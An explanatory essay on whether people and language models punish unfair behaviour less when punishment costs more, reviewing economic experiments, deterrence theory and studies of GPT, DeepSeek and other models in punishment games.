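Neither of the two main experiments on the demand for punishment found a group of people who clearly ignored the price. Anderson and Putterman identified some aggressive punishers, but even these people did less damage when it cost more. Carpenter concluded that contributors who punish free riders care little about the price, but his estimate is too imprecise to show this. In theory, being ready to punish at any price can be profitable because it deters people who know about it. If accidents can happen, though, the policy loses money once punishment costs more than a certain amount.

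### Three types of punisher

An average demand curve can fall even if only some people respond to the price, so Anderson and Putterman looked for different types among their 216 participants. Their method gives each type its own version of the tobit model, with its own response to the price and to the target's contribution. It then assigns each person to the type that best fits their ten decisions. They stopped at three types because the result made intuitive sense and searching for more would have taken too much computing, so the true number could be higher.

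The labels in the table are descriptive. The last two rows are calculated from Anderson and Putterman's estimates, for a target who contributed two dollars less than the others.

| | Rare punishers | Selective punishers | Aggressive punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 30.6% | 47.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of decisions in which they punished | 4% | 32% | 67% |
| Average damage per target | 0.24 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
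| Expected damage at a price of 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Expected damage at a price of 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

Of the 66 rare punishers, only 11 ever punished anyone, and six of those did so only when it was free or cost 0.05. Many participants wrote afterwards that punishment was irrational, because it cost money and could not benefit them, or that it was wrong. Someone who thinks punishment is wrong at any price also has a flat demand curve, at zero.

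Selective punishers responded strongly to both the offence and the price. When the price quadruples from 0.30 to 1.20, the damage they are expected to inflict falls by 90 per cent, an elasticity of about −1.7.

Aggressive punishers come closest to punishing whatever it costs. They made up less than a quarter of participants but carried out nearly half of the punishments. When they had to pay, they took about as much from someone who contributed the average amount as from a free rider. But the same rise in price cuts their expected damage by about half (an elasticity of roughly −0.5), and the estimated effect of price is four times its standard error. When punishment was free, they did more damage and took more from the worst free riders.

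This slope describes 48 people taken together. Each of them made only two decisions at each price, so a few may have ignored the price without the method detecting it. The price also never went above 1.20, so we don't know what the aggressive punishers would have done at a price of 5 or 10.

### Punishing the highest contributors

Charging for punishment made almost no difference to the share aimed at the group's highest contributors, who received 23.1 per cent of all punishments and 22.7 per cent of those that cost something. A price therefore reduces the punishment of generous players, which discourages people from contributing, by about the same proportion as other punishment.

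Players who chose their targets at random would have punished a highest contributor even more often, at least 33 per cent of the time. A group of three has six possible pairs of punisher and target, and the highest contributor is the target in two of them.

In groups that stay together, revenge is a likely reason for punishing high contributors, since free riders who have lost money can guess who took it. Anderson and Putterman's participants never met the same person twice, so they could not take revenge in this way, but some still punished high contributors. Some of this punishment came from the aggressive punishers, who largely ignored contributions when punishment had a price. The selective punishers also took slightly more from people who contributed well above the average. Anderson and Putterman point out that the safest course around such people was to contribute the average amount.

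### Contributors who punish free riders

Carpenter sorted his 72 participants by whether they contributed more or less than average over the 15 rounds, and by whether they punished low contributors, high contributors or nobody. Twenty-three people never punished. The table shows the other 49, with the first round left out of the counts.

| Group | People | Decisions to punish | Price elasticity | Main price effect (standard error) |
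|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors who punish free riders | 22 | 97 of 308 | −0.34 | −1.13 (0.90) |
| Free riders who punish free riders | 23 | 88 of 322 | −1.03 | −3.30 (0.96) |
| Free riders who punish contributors | 4 | 12 of 56 | −0.03 | −0.10 (0.63) |

Carpenter uses the word "hypocrites" for free riders who punish other free riders, and suggests that they abandon their morals when punishing becomes expensive. He describes the other two groups as principled, because the price had no statistically significant effect on how much they punished.

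But the insignificant slope for contributors who punish free riders may not be zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their main price effect runs from about −2.9 to +0.6, which includes both zero and −1.93, Carpenter's estimate for all participants together. These contributors may have ignored the price, or they may have responded to it as much as participants did overall. When Carpenter compared them directly with the hypocrites, the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

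The elasticity of −0.34 also appears to describe only the sessions in which the price fell. In the sessions with a rising price, these contributors cut the damage they did by an estimated 0.99 units more for each unit of price (standard error 0.65). With that term included, their elasticity would be about −0.9. They also contributed about 3.5 units less in those sessions, and nobody there punished at a price of 4. Carpenter suggests that they gave up on cooperation once defending it became too expensive, which would mean that they did respond to the price.

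There is even less evidence on the free riders who punish contributors, since the estimate comes from four people and 12 punishments. Carpenter acknowledges that nothing may have predicted their behaviour because there were so few observations. In the larger experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, defectors hardly ever punished at a price of 1.

### Following a norm

Even so, some people may care much less about the price than others do. Carpenter explains this as norm-following, an idea he takes from the social theorist Jon Elster. People who follow a norm act because they think they ought to, whether or not it achieves anything, so the price has little effect on what they do. Carpenter's evidence is that contributors kept punishing even though this did not detectably raise later contributions. He compares them to Maine lobster fishermen, who cut the trap lines of people who take too many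 lobsters and have even blown up boats, at the risk of heavy fines and prison.

A taste for punishment would explain the laboratory behaviour equally well, since someone who enjoys hurting free riders will keep punishing them even when they don't improve. But the fishermen have a practical reason to punish, because their income depends on the lobster stock and they work alongside the same people for years.

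Norms can also depend on cost. Most people think they ought to return a lost wallet, but not that they ought to cross the country to do it. Similarly, a person can punish out of duty but stop above a certain price, so evidence that someone follows a norm is not evidence that their demand curve is flat.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say they would not trade certain things for any amount of money. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these protected values come from rules about what one may do, regardless of the consequences. They expect people with a protected value to feel angry at the idea of a trade-off and to deny that one is necessary. Someone with a protected value against letting cheats go unpunished would not stop punishing at any price.

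The theory also predicts that quantity matters little. For example, people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The aggressive punishers fit this prediction a little, because they took about as much for a small shortfall as for a large one. But they traded punishment against money, which a protected value is supposed to prevent.

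Protected values also tend to forbid harmful acts more than harmful omissions. Taking money from a free rider is an act, while letting one off is an omission, so a protected value is more likely to stop someone from punishing than to make them punish. This is consistent with the participants' comments to Anderson and Putterman that punishment was wrong.

The main objection is that people often abandon these values when someone questions them. Baron and Leshner (2000) tested this in seven experiments in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* In one, they asked people whether any benefit could justify actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species, then asked some of them to try to think of such a benefit. The share of answers that ruled out any trade-off fell from 48 to 34 per cent for the issues people had reconsidered, and hardly changed for the others.

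In another experiment, participants said whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some of those who ate it or wipe out a wild plant. Some said they would accept it only if it did no harm. Yet these same people approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held."

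Most of the protected values survived the request for a counterexample, so some people may really hold a rule that they would not break at any price. Baron and Leshner studied what people say about public policy, and warn that their results do not predict behaviour. A person who claims that justice has no price may or may not pay for it, so the claim alone is weak evidence about their demand curve.

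### Leaving the cost out of account

People may also ignore the cost of punishment because they are not thinking about it. On a purely retributive view, a sentence should depend only on what the offender deserves, not on what prison costs. *Slippery scales* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary Americans choose sentences this way.

In the first experiment, 234 people read about a 17-year-old drug dealer and recommended between zero and six years in juvenile detention. Half of them also read that each year would cost taxpayers $148,000, which could otherwise pay for services that help offenders avoid reoffending. People who read about the cost recommended 1.96 years on average, nearly 29 per cent less than the 2.75 years recommended by the others. Information about the crimes that detention would prevent had no detectable effect.

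An earlier study by the same group helps to explain the difference. Participants who read nothing about cost recommended similar sentences to those who read that a third party, not taxpayers, would pay for the prison term. People seem to choose as though punishment were free when nobody mentions the cost, even though they care about the cost once they hear of it. *Nudges for Judges* (2022) found that Minnesota state judges also gave shorter hypothetical sentences for a robbery after reading about the negative consequences of imprisonment.

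Aharoni and colleagues also found that people need no new information to change their minds. In their second experiment, with 301 people, those who first listed three negative consequences of detention recommended sentences about 20 per cent shorter than those who first listed three unrelated words. However, only a quarter of the consequences concerned money or other uses for it. Half concerned harm to the offender, which in a demand curve is part of the quantity of punishment, not its price. Some people may therefore have been more lenient out of sympathy.

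It is less clear whether committed retributivists respond to cost. In the first experiment, those who ranked retribution among their main reasons for punishment recommended sentences averaging 2.86 years when they knew the cost and 2.98 when they did not. The standard errors are about half a year each, so the true effect could be anywhere from a cut of a year and a half to an increase of more than a year. Aharoni and colleagues found no significant difference between retributivists and other people, but acknowledge their test may have been too weak to detect one.

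These experiments also differ from the games in who pays. A year of detention costs the person recommending it almost nothing, because all taxpayers share the cost. Participants in the games paid from their own earnings and saw the price with each decision, so they are less likely to have overlooked it. Inattention is a better explanation for flat demand when people don't see the cost or somebody else pays it.

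### A threat that works because it ignores the cost

Under all of these explanations, the punisher loses money. But indifference to price can also be profitable if other people know about it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in his work on threats and deterrence.

Suppose one player can take 4 units from another in every round. The victim can then remove 6 units from the exploiter, but this costs the victim 20, a price of about 3.33 per unit removed. Once the exploiter has taken the money, punishment only makes the victim poorer. A victim who weighs the cost will not punish, and an exploiter who knows this will take 4 units every round.

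Now suppose everyone knows the victim will punish whatever it costs. An exploiter who takes 4 units and then loses 6 ends up 2 units worse off, so taking nothing is better. As long as the threat works, the victim keeps the 4 units and never has to pay the 20 units for punishing.

The exploiter does not consider what punishment costs the victim, so the threat would deter just as well if punishment cost 200. But if everyone knew that the victim would pay no more than 3 per unit of damage, exploiters would take advantage whenever the price was higher.

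The difficulty is making people believe the threat. Schelling assumed that the person making a threat could commit to it. Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) and Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) suggest that emotions can provide the commitment, because an angry person may carry out a threat that a calm person would drop.

*Predictably Angry* (2017) points out that this works only if others can tell in advance who will get angry, and if anger leads to destructive behaviour. In its experiment, responders in an ultimatum game had their photos taken before they knew what they would be playing. Observers then saw pairs of photos, each showing one person who had refused a low offer and one who had accepted. The paper concludes that faces give a credible signal of who will be destructive.

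Angry faces can also lead to larger offers. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers in an ultimatum game received a written threat with a film clip of a face. When the threat was a demand for 70 per cent of the money, which was not very credible, they offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. The expression made no difference when the threat was credible.

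Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, built a model of how anger could make a threat credible. In their example, the first player can share, which gives the first player 7 units and the second player 13. Or the first player can grab, and the second player must then either accept a split of 17 and 3 or reduce both to zero. Punishing a grab costs the second player 3 units and removes 17, a price of about 0.18. The model defines frustration as the gap between what players expected and the best they can still get:

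satisfaction = own money − k × frustration × other player's money

The number *k* measures how strongly frustration makes a person want to hurt the other player. If the second player expected 13 and can now get at most 3, the frustration is 10. Accepting the grab is worth 3 − k × 10 × 17 and punishing it is worth 0, so the second player punishes if k is above about 0.018. A player who expected the grab feels no frustration and accepts the 3 units. A threat to punish can change the second player's response, because if the first player believes the threat and the second player knows this, the second player expects 13 and will be angry to get less.

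In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, some second players could send a message before the other player chose. Threats changed what people expected, made costly punishment more common and deterred exploitation.

This kind of anger still has a price limit, because in the model a frustrated player punishes only when the price is below k × frustration. The victim in the earlier example unexpectedly loses 4 units, so they would punish at a price of 3.33 only if k were above 0.83. Anger can therefore make a threat credible without making the demand curve flat at every price.

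### When a flat curve is a policy and when it is a fault

The example so far assumes that the threat always works. Suppose the other player takes the 4 units by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. The victim has to punish these accidents too, because otherwise exploiters would pretend that their offences were accidents. The punishments cost the victim 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit per round on average, or more if the other player retaliates.

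The victim also loses the 4 units in each of those rounds, which adds 0.2 per round and brings the total to 1.2. That is still better than losing 4 units in every round, so the policy is worth having. But it would stop being worth having if punishment were expensive enough. With a cost of c per punishment and accidents in a share e of rounds, the policy pays only if:

e × (c + 4) < 4

| Share of rounds with an accidental offence | Highest cost at which the policy breaks even |
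|---|---|
| 1% | 396 |
| 5% | 76 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 20% | 16 |

At a cost of 20, the policy is worthwhile as long as accidents happen in fewer than one round in six. If they happen in 5 per cent of rounds, it is sensible to punish at any cost up to 76, so the demand curve is flat up to that point and then drops to zero. A punisher could justify a curve that stays flat at every cost only if accidents never happened.

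A flat curve is also a fault if nobody can find out about it in advance. Participants in the experiments by Carpenter and by Anderson and Putterman were anonymous and could not build a reputation, so a readiness to punish at any price could not have protected them. That readiness might still be part of a character that benefits them in ordinary life. If anger is hard to fake and hard to switch off, the same person will sometimes get angry where it does no good, and to judge that person fairly, we have to count the exploitation their temper prevents elsewhere.

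The amount of damage matters too. Any loss of more than 4 units deters the exploiter if it is certain, so removing 5 would work as well as removing 6 and would cost about 17 units instead of 20. A punisher who wants to deter has good reason to keep removing 5 units as the price rises, but no reason to remove 12 at any price above zero.

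## Do language models punish less when it costs them more?

Some do, but most of the models tested respond to the cost far less than people do. The main evidence comes from a game in which an observer could pay to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided money unfairly. As the cost rose from 1 point to 9, the share of people who punished the most unfair division fell from 76 to 32 per cent. None of the four language models dropped below 80 per cent. But when the division was only slightly unfair, one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, responded to the cost about as strongly as people did.

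Punishment was cheap throughout this game, so the results don't show what the models would do at the higher prices people faced in other experiments.

### An observer with ten points

Liu and colleagues used a game with three players. The first two earn 30 points together. The first player, the divider, keeps between 15 and 20 points and gives the rest to the second, who has to accept. The participant is the third player, an observer who holds 10 points and has no stake in the division. The observer can leave the division alone or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The second player's share stays the same either way.

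Each participant faced all 60 combinations of six divisions and ten costs in random order, with a new pair of players every time. A computer set both the division and the cost.

At a cost of 9, the price is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45 against a divider who kept 20 points, 9 ÷ 16, or about 0.56, against one who kept 16, and 0.60 against one who divided equally. The price therefore never reached 1, a level at which some people in the experiments by Falk and colleagues and by Anderson and Putterman still punished.

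The amount of punishment is all or nothing, as in an ordinary ultimatum game. A divider who keeps 16 points has taken one more than an equal share, but an observer can only remove all 16 or none. Average damage therefore depends only on how many observers punish.

The human participants were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults recruited online, with an average age of about 24. The models were GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-3.5 and V3 answer directly.

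For each model, Liu and colleagues created 1,017 agents, each imitating one of the human participants. The agent's prompt listed that person's age, sex, location and scores on questionnaires about sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, depression, autistic traits and concern for others. It also included an instruction to forget that it was an AI. In each trial, both people and agents rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once about the division and once about their own choice.

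### How often they punished at each cost

People punished in 35 per cent of all trials. Among the models, o3-mini punished in 68 per cent, R1 in 79, V3 in 82 and GPT-3.5 in 86. An agent that punished every unequal division and no equal one would punish in 50 of the 60 trials, or 83 per cent, and V3 did almost exactly that.

The next table compares the mildest offence with the worst one. The percentages come from adding up the estimates in Liu and colleagues' regression, which treats each division and each cost as a separate category. The elasticities use the logarithmic formula from the first section. For people facing a 20:10 division, for example, it gives:

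ln(31.9 ÷ 76.3) ÷ ln(9 ÷ 1) ≈ −0.40

| | 16:14 division, cost of 1 | 16:14 division, cost of 9 | Elasticity | 20:10 division, cost of 1 | 20:10 division, cost of 9 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 9% | −0.46 | 76% | 32% | −0.40 |
| o3-mini | 89% | 35% | −0.43 | 95% | 82% | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 85% | −0.05 | 98% | 90% | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 92% | +0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
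| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 89% | +0.13 | 98% | 99% | 0 |

The human elasticities are close to the value of about −0.5 that Anderson and Putterman found with their lowest set of prices, even though the two games are very different.

Liu and colleagues describe the models as following a threshold. The models left equal divisions alone, punished heavily as soon as the division reached 16:14, and punished more unfair divisions about as much. The pattern is clearest when punishment was free, where o3-mini punished 1 per cent of equal divisions and 99 per cent of 16:14 divisions, while people punished 20 and 39 per cent.

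The instructions may have encouraged such a sharp line by telling the models that giving the second player exactly 15 "may indicate a fair distribution" and that other divisions were "not absolutely fair". But people received similar instructions and reacted much less sharply, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

The threshold describes o3-mini poorly when punishment is expensive. At a cost of 9, it punished 35 per cent of 16:14 divisions, 63 per cent of 17:13 and 82 per cent of 20:10. Its punishment of 16:14 divisions also fell at every step as the cost rose from 0 to 9, as in an ordinary demand curve.

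DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of a flat demand curve. It punished nearly every division of 17:13 or worse at every cost. R1's punishment rate fell slightly, by 8 or 9 percentage points, as the cost rose from 1 to 9.

GPT-3.5 punished slightly unfair divisions more often at a cost of 9 than at a cost of 1, but its choices followed no clear pattern. It punished 42 per cent of equal divisions when punishment was free, 83 per cent at a cost of 4 and 35 per cent at a cost of 5. It also played under different conditions because it at first refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the prompts. Liu and colleagues added a message saying that the task was hypothetical and had no real consequences, which, taken literally, removes any reason to save points. GPT-3.5's results are therefore weak evidence about how models respond to cost.

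### High cut-offs and small responses

A flat curve in this game shows only that a model's cut-off price is above the range tested. An agent that would pay up to 0.70 for each point of damage would punish at every price tested, as V3 did, but would stop at a price of 1. In Carpenter's rising-price sessions, people did not stop punishing until the price reached 4.

How responsive R1 looks to cost also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or odds. R1's punishment of 20:10 divisions fell from 98 to 90 per cent, while people's fell from 76 to 32 per cent. The odds of punishing, however, fell by similar factors, about sixfold for R1 (from about 55 to 1 to about 9 to 1) and sevenfold for people (from about 3.2 to 1 to about 0.47 to 1). In Liu and colleagues' regression of the log odds of punishing, the effect of cost at an average division was slightly larger for o3-mini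 (−1.01) and R1 (−0.97) than for people (−0.81).

The damage R1 inflicted hardly changed with cost. Even at the highest cost, a divider who faces R1 will lose everything about nine times in ten. But the odds are compatible with a model that weighs cost about as much as people do and is much more inclined to punish. The low prices in this game would rarely change such a model's decision. Higher prices would distinguish it from a model that gives cost no weight.

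### How much weight cost had in predicting the choice

The comparison that Liu and colleagues emphasise uses a different measure. For each group, they trained a program to predict whether a participant would punish, using four inputs: the unfairness of the division, the cost of punishing, and the pleasantness and intensity of the participant's feelings about the division. They then used SHAP, which splits the credit for each prediction among the inputs. They measured the influence of cost as its average share of the credit multiplied by a correlation, which is negative if higher costs made the program predict less punishment.

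| | Cost's share of the credit | Correlation | Pull of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | −0.93 | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | 27% | −0.86 | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | −0.89 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | −0.81 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | +0.51 | +0.142 |

This number does not measure how much punishment falls when the price rises, so it is not an elasticity. It also depends on the other inputs, because the four shares add up to 100 per cent. Cost's share can be smaller simply because another input predicts the choice better.

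Feelings received a large share of the credit in three of the models. For o3-mini, the two feelings ratings received about 65 per cent of the credit, compared with 35 per cent for people. But people rated their feelings about the division before they saw the cost, whereas the models received the division and the cost in the same prompt and returned the ratings and a choice in a single line. The models' ratings could therefore already reflect the cost, or a choice reached in the written reasoning.

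For the same division, V3 reported more negative feelings when punishment cost more, whereas people's feelings hardly changed. Cost may therefore have affected V3's reported feelings. If it did, and those feelings help predict the choice, SHAP will attribute some of cost's influence to them and may understate how much cost mattered to the models.

Another of the study's findings has a similar problem. As the cost of punishing rose, the part of unfairness's effect that came through negative feelings weakened in people but strengthened in the two reasoning models, tripling in o3-mini between low and high costs. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated emotion pushes these models towards punishment when it is expensive.

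A simpler explanation for o3-mini's results is that every agent took cost into account and stopped punishing above some cut-off price, but agents reporting more negative feelings may have had higher cut-offs. When punishment was cheap, o3-mini punished nearly every unequal division, so its reported feelings could make little difference. At higher costs some agents stopped punishing, and those reporting more negative feelings were less likely to stop.

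### Asking about feelings

To test whether feelings influence punishment, Liu and colleagues also had all 4,068 agents play the 60 trials without being asked about feelings, returning only their choices. Asking about feelings increased punishment overall. The increase was much larger for GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than for people, and about the same for o3-mini as for people.

The human part of this test was much smaller. Seventy-six people made five choices without reporting their feelings, then ten while reporting them on a grid, then five more without. They punished more often once they began reporting their feelings, and continued to do so after they stopped reporting them. Another 66 people solved simple sums instead and entered the answers on the same kind of grid. This did not detectably change how often they punished, so the increase does not seem to come from having an extra task.

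The question about feelings also made the models less sensitive to cost. The table gives the study's estimates of how much each extra point of cost changed the log odds of punishing.

| | Without a question about feelings | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | −0.37 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Without the question about feelings, R1's response to cost fell by more than half, and V3's, which was already small, nearly disappeared. In the main comparison, people and agents both had to report feelings in every trial, so they answered the same questions. But anyone who uses a model as an agent is unlikely to ask how it feels before each decision, so the figures without the question are a better guide to what it would do in practice.

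The researchers describe the sums as a control for people only. When a model did not have to report feelings, it also wrote less before choosing, because the prompt allowed only a 0 or 1, so some of the difference may come from the longer answer. Liu and colleagues argue that the result is evidence for an intermediate emotional state and against a fixed rule, but a prompt that mentions feelings could also lead a model to apply its rule more strictly.

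R1's written reasoning contained more words associated with anger before a decision to punish than before a decision to accept, with average scores of 8.3 and 4.9. Compared with people's explanations of their choices, R1's reasoning contained relatively more emotional words and relatively fewer words about fairness. The difference in words about cost was smaller.

R1 also became more punitive over the trials. After it punished on one trial, its reasoning on the next tended to be more negative, and it was then more likely to punish again. People did not become more punitive in this way. The divider was a different player every time, so R1 was not retaliating against a repeat offender. Because the trials were in random order, this tendency should not make R1 appear to respond to cost when it does not, but it could make a real response harder to detect.

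### Tiny stakes, borrowed personalities and old models

People had very little money at stake. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the highest cost of punishing was 0.09 yuan, or about one US cent. Someone who never punished would have earned 6 yuan from all 60 trials, which is less than a dollar. Even so, people punished less than half as much when it cost 9 points as when it cost 1. They might respond more strongly if they had more to lose, which would widen the gap between people and models. The models' prompts gave the amounts in dollars, but the models received no actual money.

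The personas also affected the result. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, and the share of the credit that went to cost changed considerably:

| | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 44% |

The figure for people was 31 per cent. The finding that cost had less weight in all four models than in people therefore holds only when the models were imitating particular people. Without a persona, cost predicted o3-mini's choices better than it predicted people's.

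The shares depend on all four inputs, so this does not prove that o3-mini became more responsive to cost. Agents without personas differ less from one another, which leaves less variation for their feelings to explain. Liu and colleagues preferred the personas because they made the models' behaviour more like people's overall, which is a good reason to use them when simulating human participants. The version without personas is more relevant to how a model responds to the cost of punishment when it acts as an ordinary agent.

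All four models are now several generations old. The GPT-3.5 version dates from January 2024, and the newest, R1, from May 2025. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are developing as children do, from rigid and emotional judgements towards a balance between fairness and cost. If so, current models should be more sensitive to cost than these four were.

But the release dates do not support a steady trend. The model that responded most, o3-mini, came out in January 2025, before the versions of V3 and R1 in the study. The results fit better with a difference between models that reason before answering and models that don't, because each company's reasoning model responded more than its other model. V3 and R1 are the fairer comparison because they came out only two months apart, while GPT-3.5 and o3-mini are separated by a year of other improvements. Two pairs of models are too few to establish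 a general rule.

### The same game with five models

A smaller study, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also found large differences between models. It compared 54 people with agents based on five models in nearly the same game. Punishing cost up to 10 points, so the highest price against a divider who kept 20 points was 0.50. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

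People punished less as the cost rose or the division became fairer. The models behaved as follows:

| Model | How often it punished | Response to cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | often when the division was unfair, rarely when it was fair | closest to people's |
| DeepSeek-V3 | very often for every unequal division | largely ignored it |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | often | weak |
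| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) | rarely | weak |

Three of the five language models that Zhou and colleagues tested hardly responded to the cost of enforcing a norm, so their conclusion that language-model agents are sensitive to this cost is too general. Zhou and colleagues also do not estimate the slope for any model, so readers cannot convert their results into elasticities.

V3 punished almost regardless of cost in both studies, so this is the best-supported result for any single model. GPT-3.5 was much less consistent. It usually left fair divisions unpunished in this study but punished many of them in the larger one. The prompts differed in several ways, including the personas and the scale for reporting feelings, and Zhou and colleagues do not mention telling GPT-3.5 that the task was hypothetical. A demand curve for GPT-3.5 therefore seems to reflect the particular prompt as much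 as the model.

A model can have a flat demand curve without punishing harshly. Qwen-2.5's curve was flat because the model seldom punished at any cost, like the participants in Anderson and Putterman's experiment who thought punishment was wrong or irrational.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how the models respond to money in other situations. People and models rated how willing they were to do things such as volunteer, donate or lend a camera, with and without a reward. The rewards worked well on people but had mixed effects on the models. Only GPT-4o and V3 became more willing in all six situations, and by less than people did. So V3's insensitivity to the cost of punishment may not extend to money in general. But some of the reward descriptions also presented the act as kind or useful, and V3 may have responded to that.

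In a further experiment, GPT-4o and V3 themselves faced unfair policies. One policy required everyone to donate 1,000 yuan regardless of income, and the agent had a low income. Under another, some volunteers did not receive a promised reward. The agents' willingness to help others fell by 19 to 23 per cent after the required donation and by 25 to 32 per cent after the missing reward. In a simulated social network, the decline spread to agents that had not been treated unfairly.

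The agents in that experiment gave up nothing by becoming less helpful, so their reaction had no price. The experiment does show that unfairness can change what these two models do even when the prompt offers no option to punish.

### Group experiments with one price

Several other studies let language models punish one another in groups, but at a single price. These studies can show whether models punish, whom they target and how punishment affects cooperation, but not how much less the models would punish if punishing cost more.

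In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), for example, the price of punishment is always 0.3. Three agents play as cooperators and three as free riders, and each side follows written principles that the experiment gradually revises to improve that side's score. The amount of punishment depends partly on these principles, so even if the price varied, the demand curve would reflect the instructions as well as the model.

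Low spending can also be a sign that punishment is working, as in Nikiforakis and Normann's groups with the cheapest punishment. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes two five-round public goods games, one with punishment and one without. Contributions fell from 46 per cent of the agents' resources to nothing in the game without punishment. In the other game, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent after the first round and stayed there, although the agents bought no more punishment.

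Agents in a group may also punish less because they expect others to do it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes a version of a simulated marketplace designed to test whether agents will punish cheats at their own expense or leave it to others. Liu and colleagues' game is better suited to measuring the effect of price because its single observer can't rely on anyone else to punish.

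The marketplace paper also summarises an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in which language models played a public goods game and could pay to sanction one another. Models without special training in reasoning sustained contributions of 69 to 94 per cent. Reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed only 27 to 63 per cent, and their written reasoning included explicit arguments for free riding. This is consistent with the observer game, where reasoning models responded more to cost. In both games, they seem to give more weight to their own earnings. But contributing is a different decision from punishing, and these figures do not show how the models would react if the price of a sanction changed.

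A demand curve is also hard to interpret if a model punishes the wrong players. Teo added punishment to the public goods game with the Qwen models and found that they generally punished players more heavily if they had contributed more. The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception and mainly punished low contributors. Revenge did not explain the misdirected punishment, because the amount an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the amount it gave in the next. The wording did not explain it either, whether the sanction was called a punishment, a deduction or a fee. If such a model bought less punishment at a higher price, we would learn little about its willingness to punish free riders.

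Two other studies changed something other than the price. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated observers punished selfish behaviour 16 percentage points less often in private than when others could see them. The price was the same in both cases, but being seen can bring a later reward because people tend to trust those who punish unfairness. These agents therefore adjusted their punishment to their interests, though the researchers had first selected an agent design that reproduced human behaviour in a similar game.

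In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play the ultimatum game with different sums of money and against either a human or an AI. As in the human versions, a larger sum does not change the price of refusing a given share. Comparing opponents is more useful for studying punishment, because it can show whether a model is more willing to harm one kind of opponent than the other when the price and the offence are the same.

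## How can one tell a script from a grievance or an ignored price?

Researchers can tell these apart by changing something other than the price and checking whether the punishment changes. An agent that follows a learned script may stop punishing when the wording changes. An agent with a grievance will punish the player who harmed it whatever the price, but will punish less as the price rises when the same player has harmed someone else. An agent that overlooks the price of punishment will probably overlook other prices too. Researchers have tried several of these tests on language models, but mostly one at a time and without varying the price of punishment.

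The prices also have to go well above 1, or a high cut-off price will look like a flat curve.

### What each explanation predicts

A flat curve can have at least four causes. The agent may be following a learned rule, such as "punish anyone who free rides." It may have a grievance that outweighs any price it can afford. It may have misread the price or be treating it as pretend. Or it may be deliberately punishing at any price so that others leave it alone.

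| What changes | Learned rule | Grievance without limit | Price not taken in | Deliberate deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording, with the same payoffs | Punishment may stop or start at every price | No change | The agent may begin to respond to price | No change |
| The target harmed someone else instead of the agent | No change | Less punishment, and price matters | Still flat | Less punishment, unless the agent wants to protect others |
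| Others have already punished the target | No change | No change | Perhaps less punishment, but still flat | Little or none once the offence no longer pays |
| The agent and the target will never meet again, and nobody is watching | No change | No change | Perhaps less punishment, but still flat | Punishment stops |
| The agent has ten times the budget | Same damage | Damage rises with the budget | No clear prediction | Same damage, just enough to deter |

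The budget test works only if the agent can choose how much damage to do. It is the best way to separate a grievance from a rule like "retaliate against whoever harmed you", because the two look the same in most other rows.

The test for a deterrent can miss a fixed habit of punishing that an agent may have learned in training because the habit once deterred others. Like a person with a quick temper, that agent would keep punishing in a final anonymous round, where punishment can't deter anyone.

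### Changing the wording

A small change in wording can stop a model from responding to a price. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between itself and another player at 25 different sets of prices. When the prompt stated prices as "1 point = X units", the model gave less to whichever side had become more expensive, and the correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.951. When the prompt stated the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", the correlation was +0.267.

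Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 also answered three questions about the rules correctly in all 25 runs. A model can therefore answer such questions correctly and still fail to use the price when it is restated. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 defaulted to an even split, which is common in texts about dividing money. Newer models may handle restated prices better, but an experimenter would have to test them.

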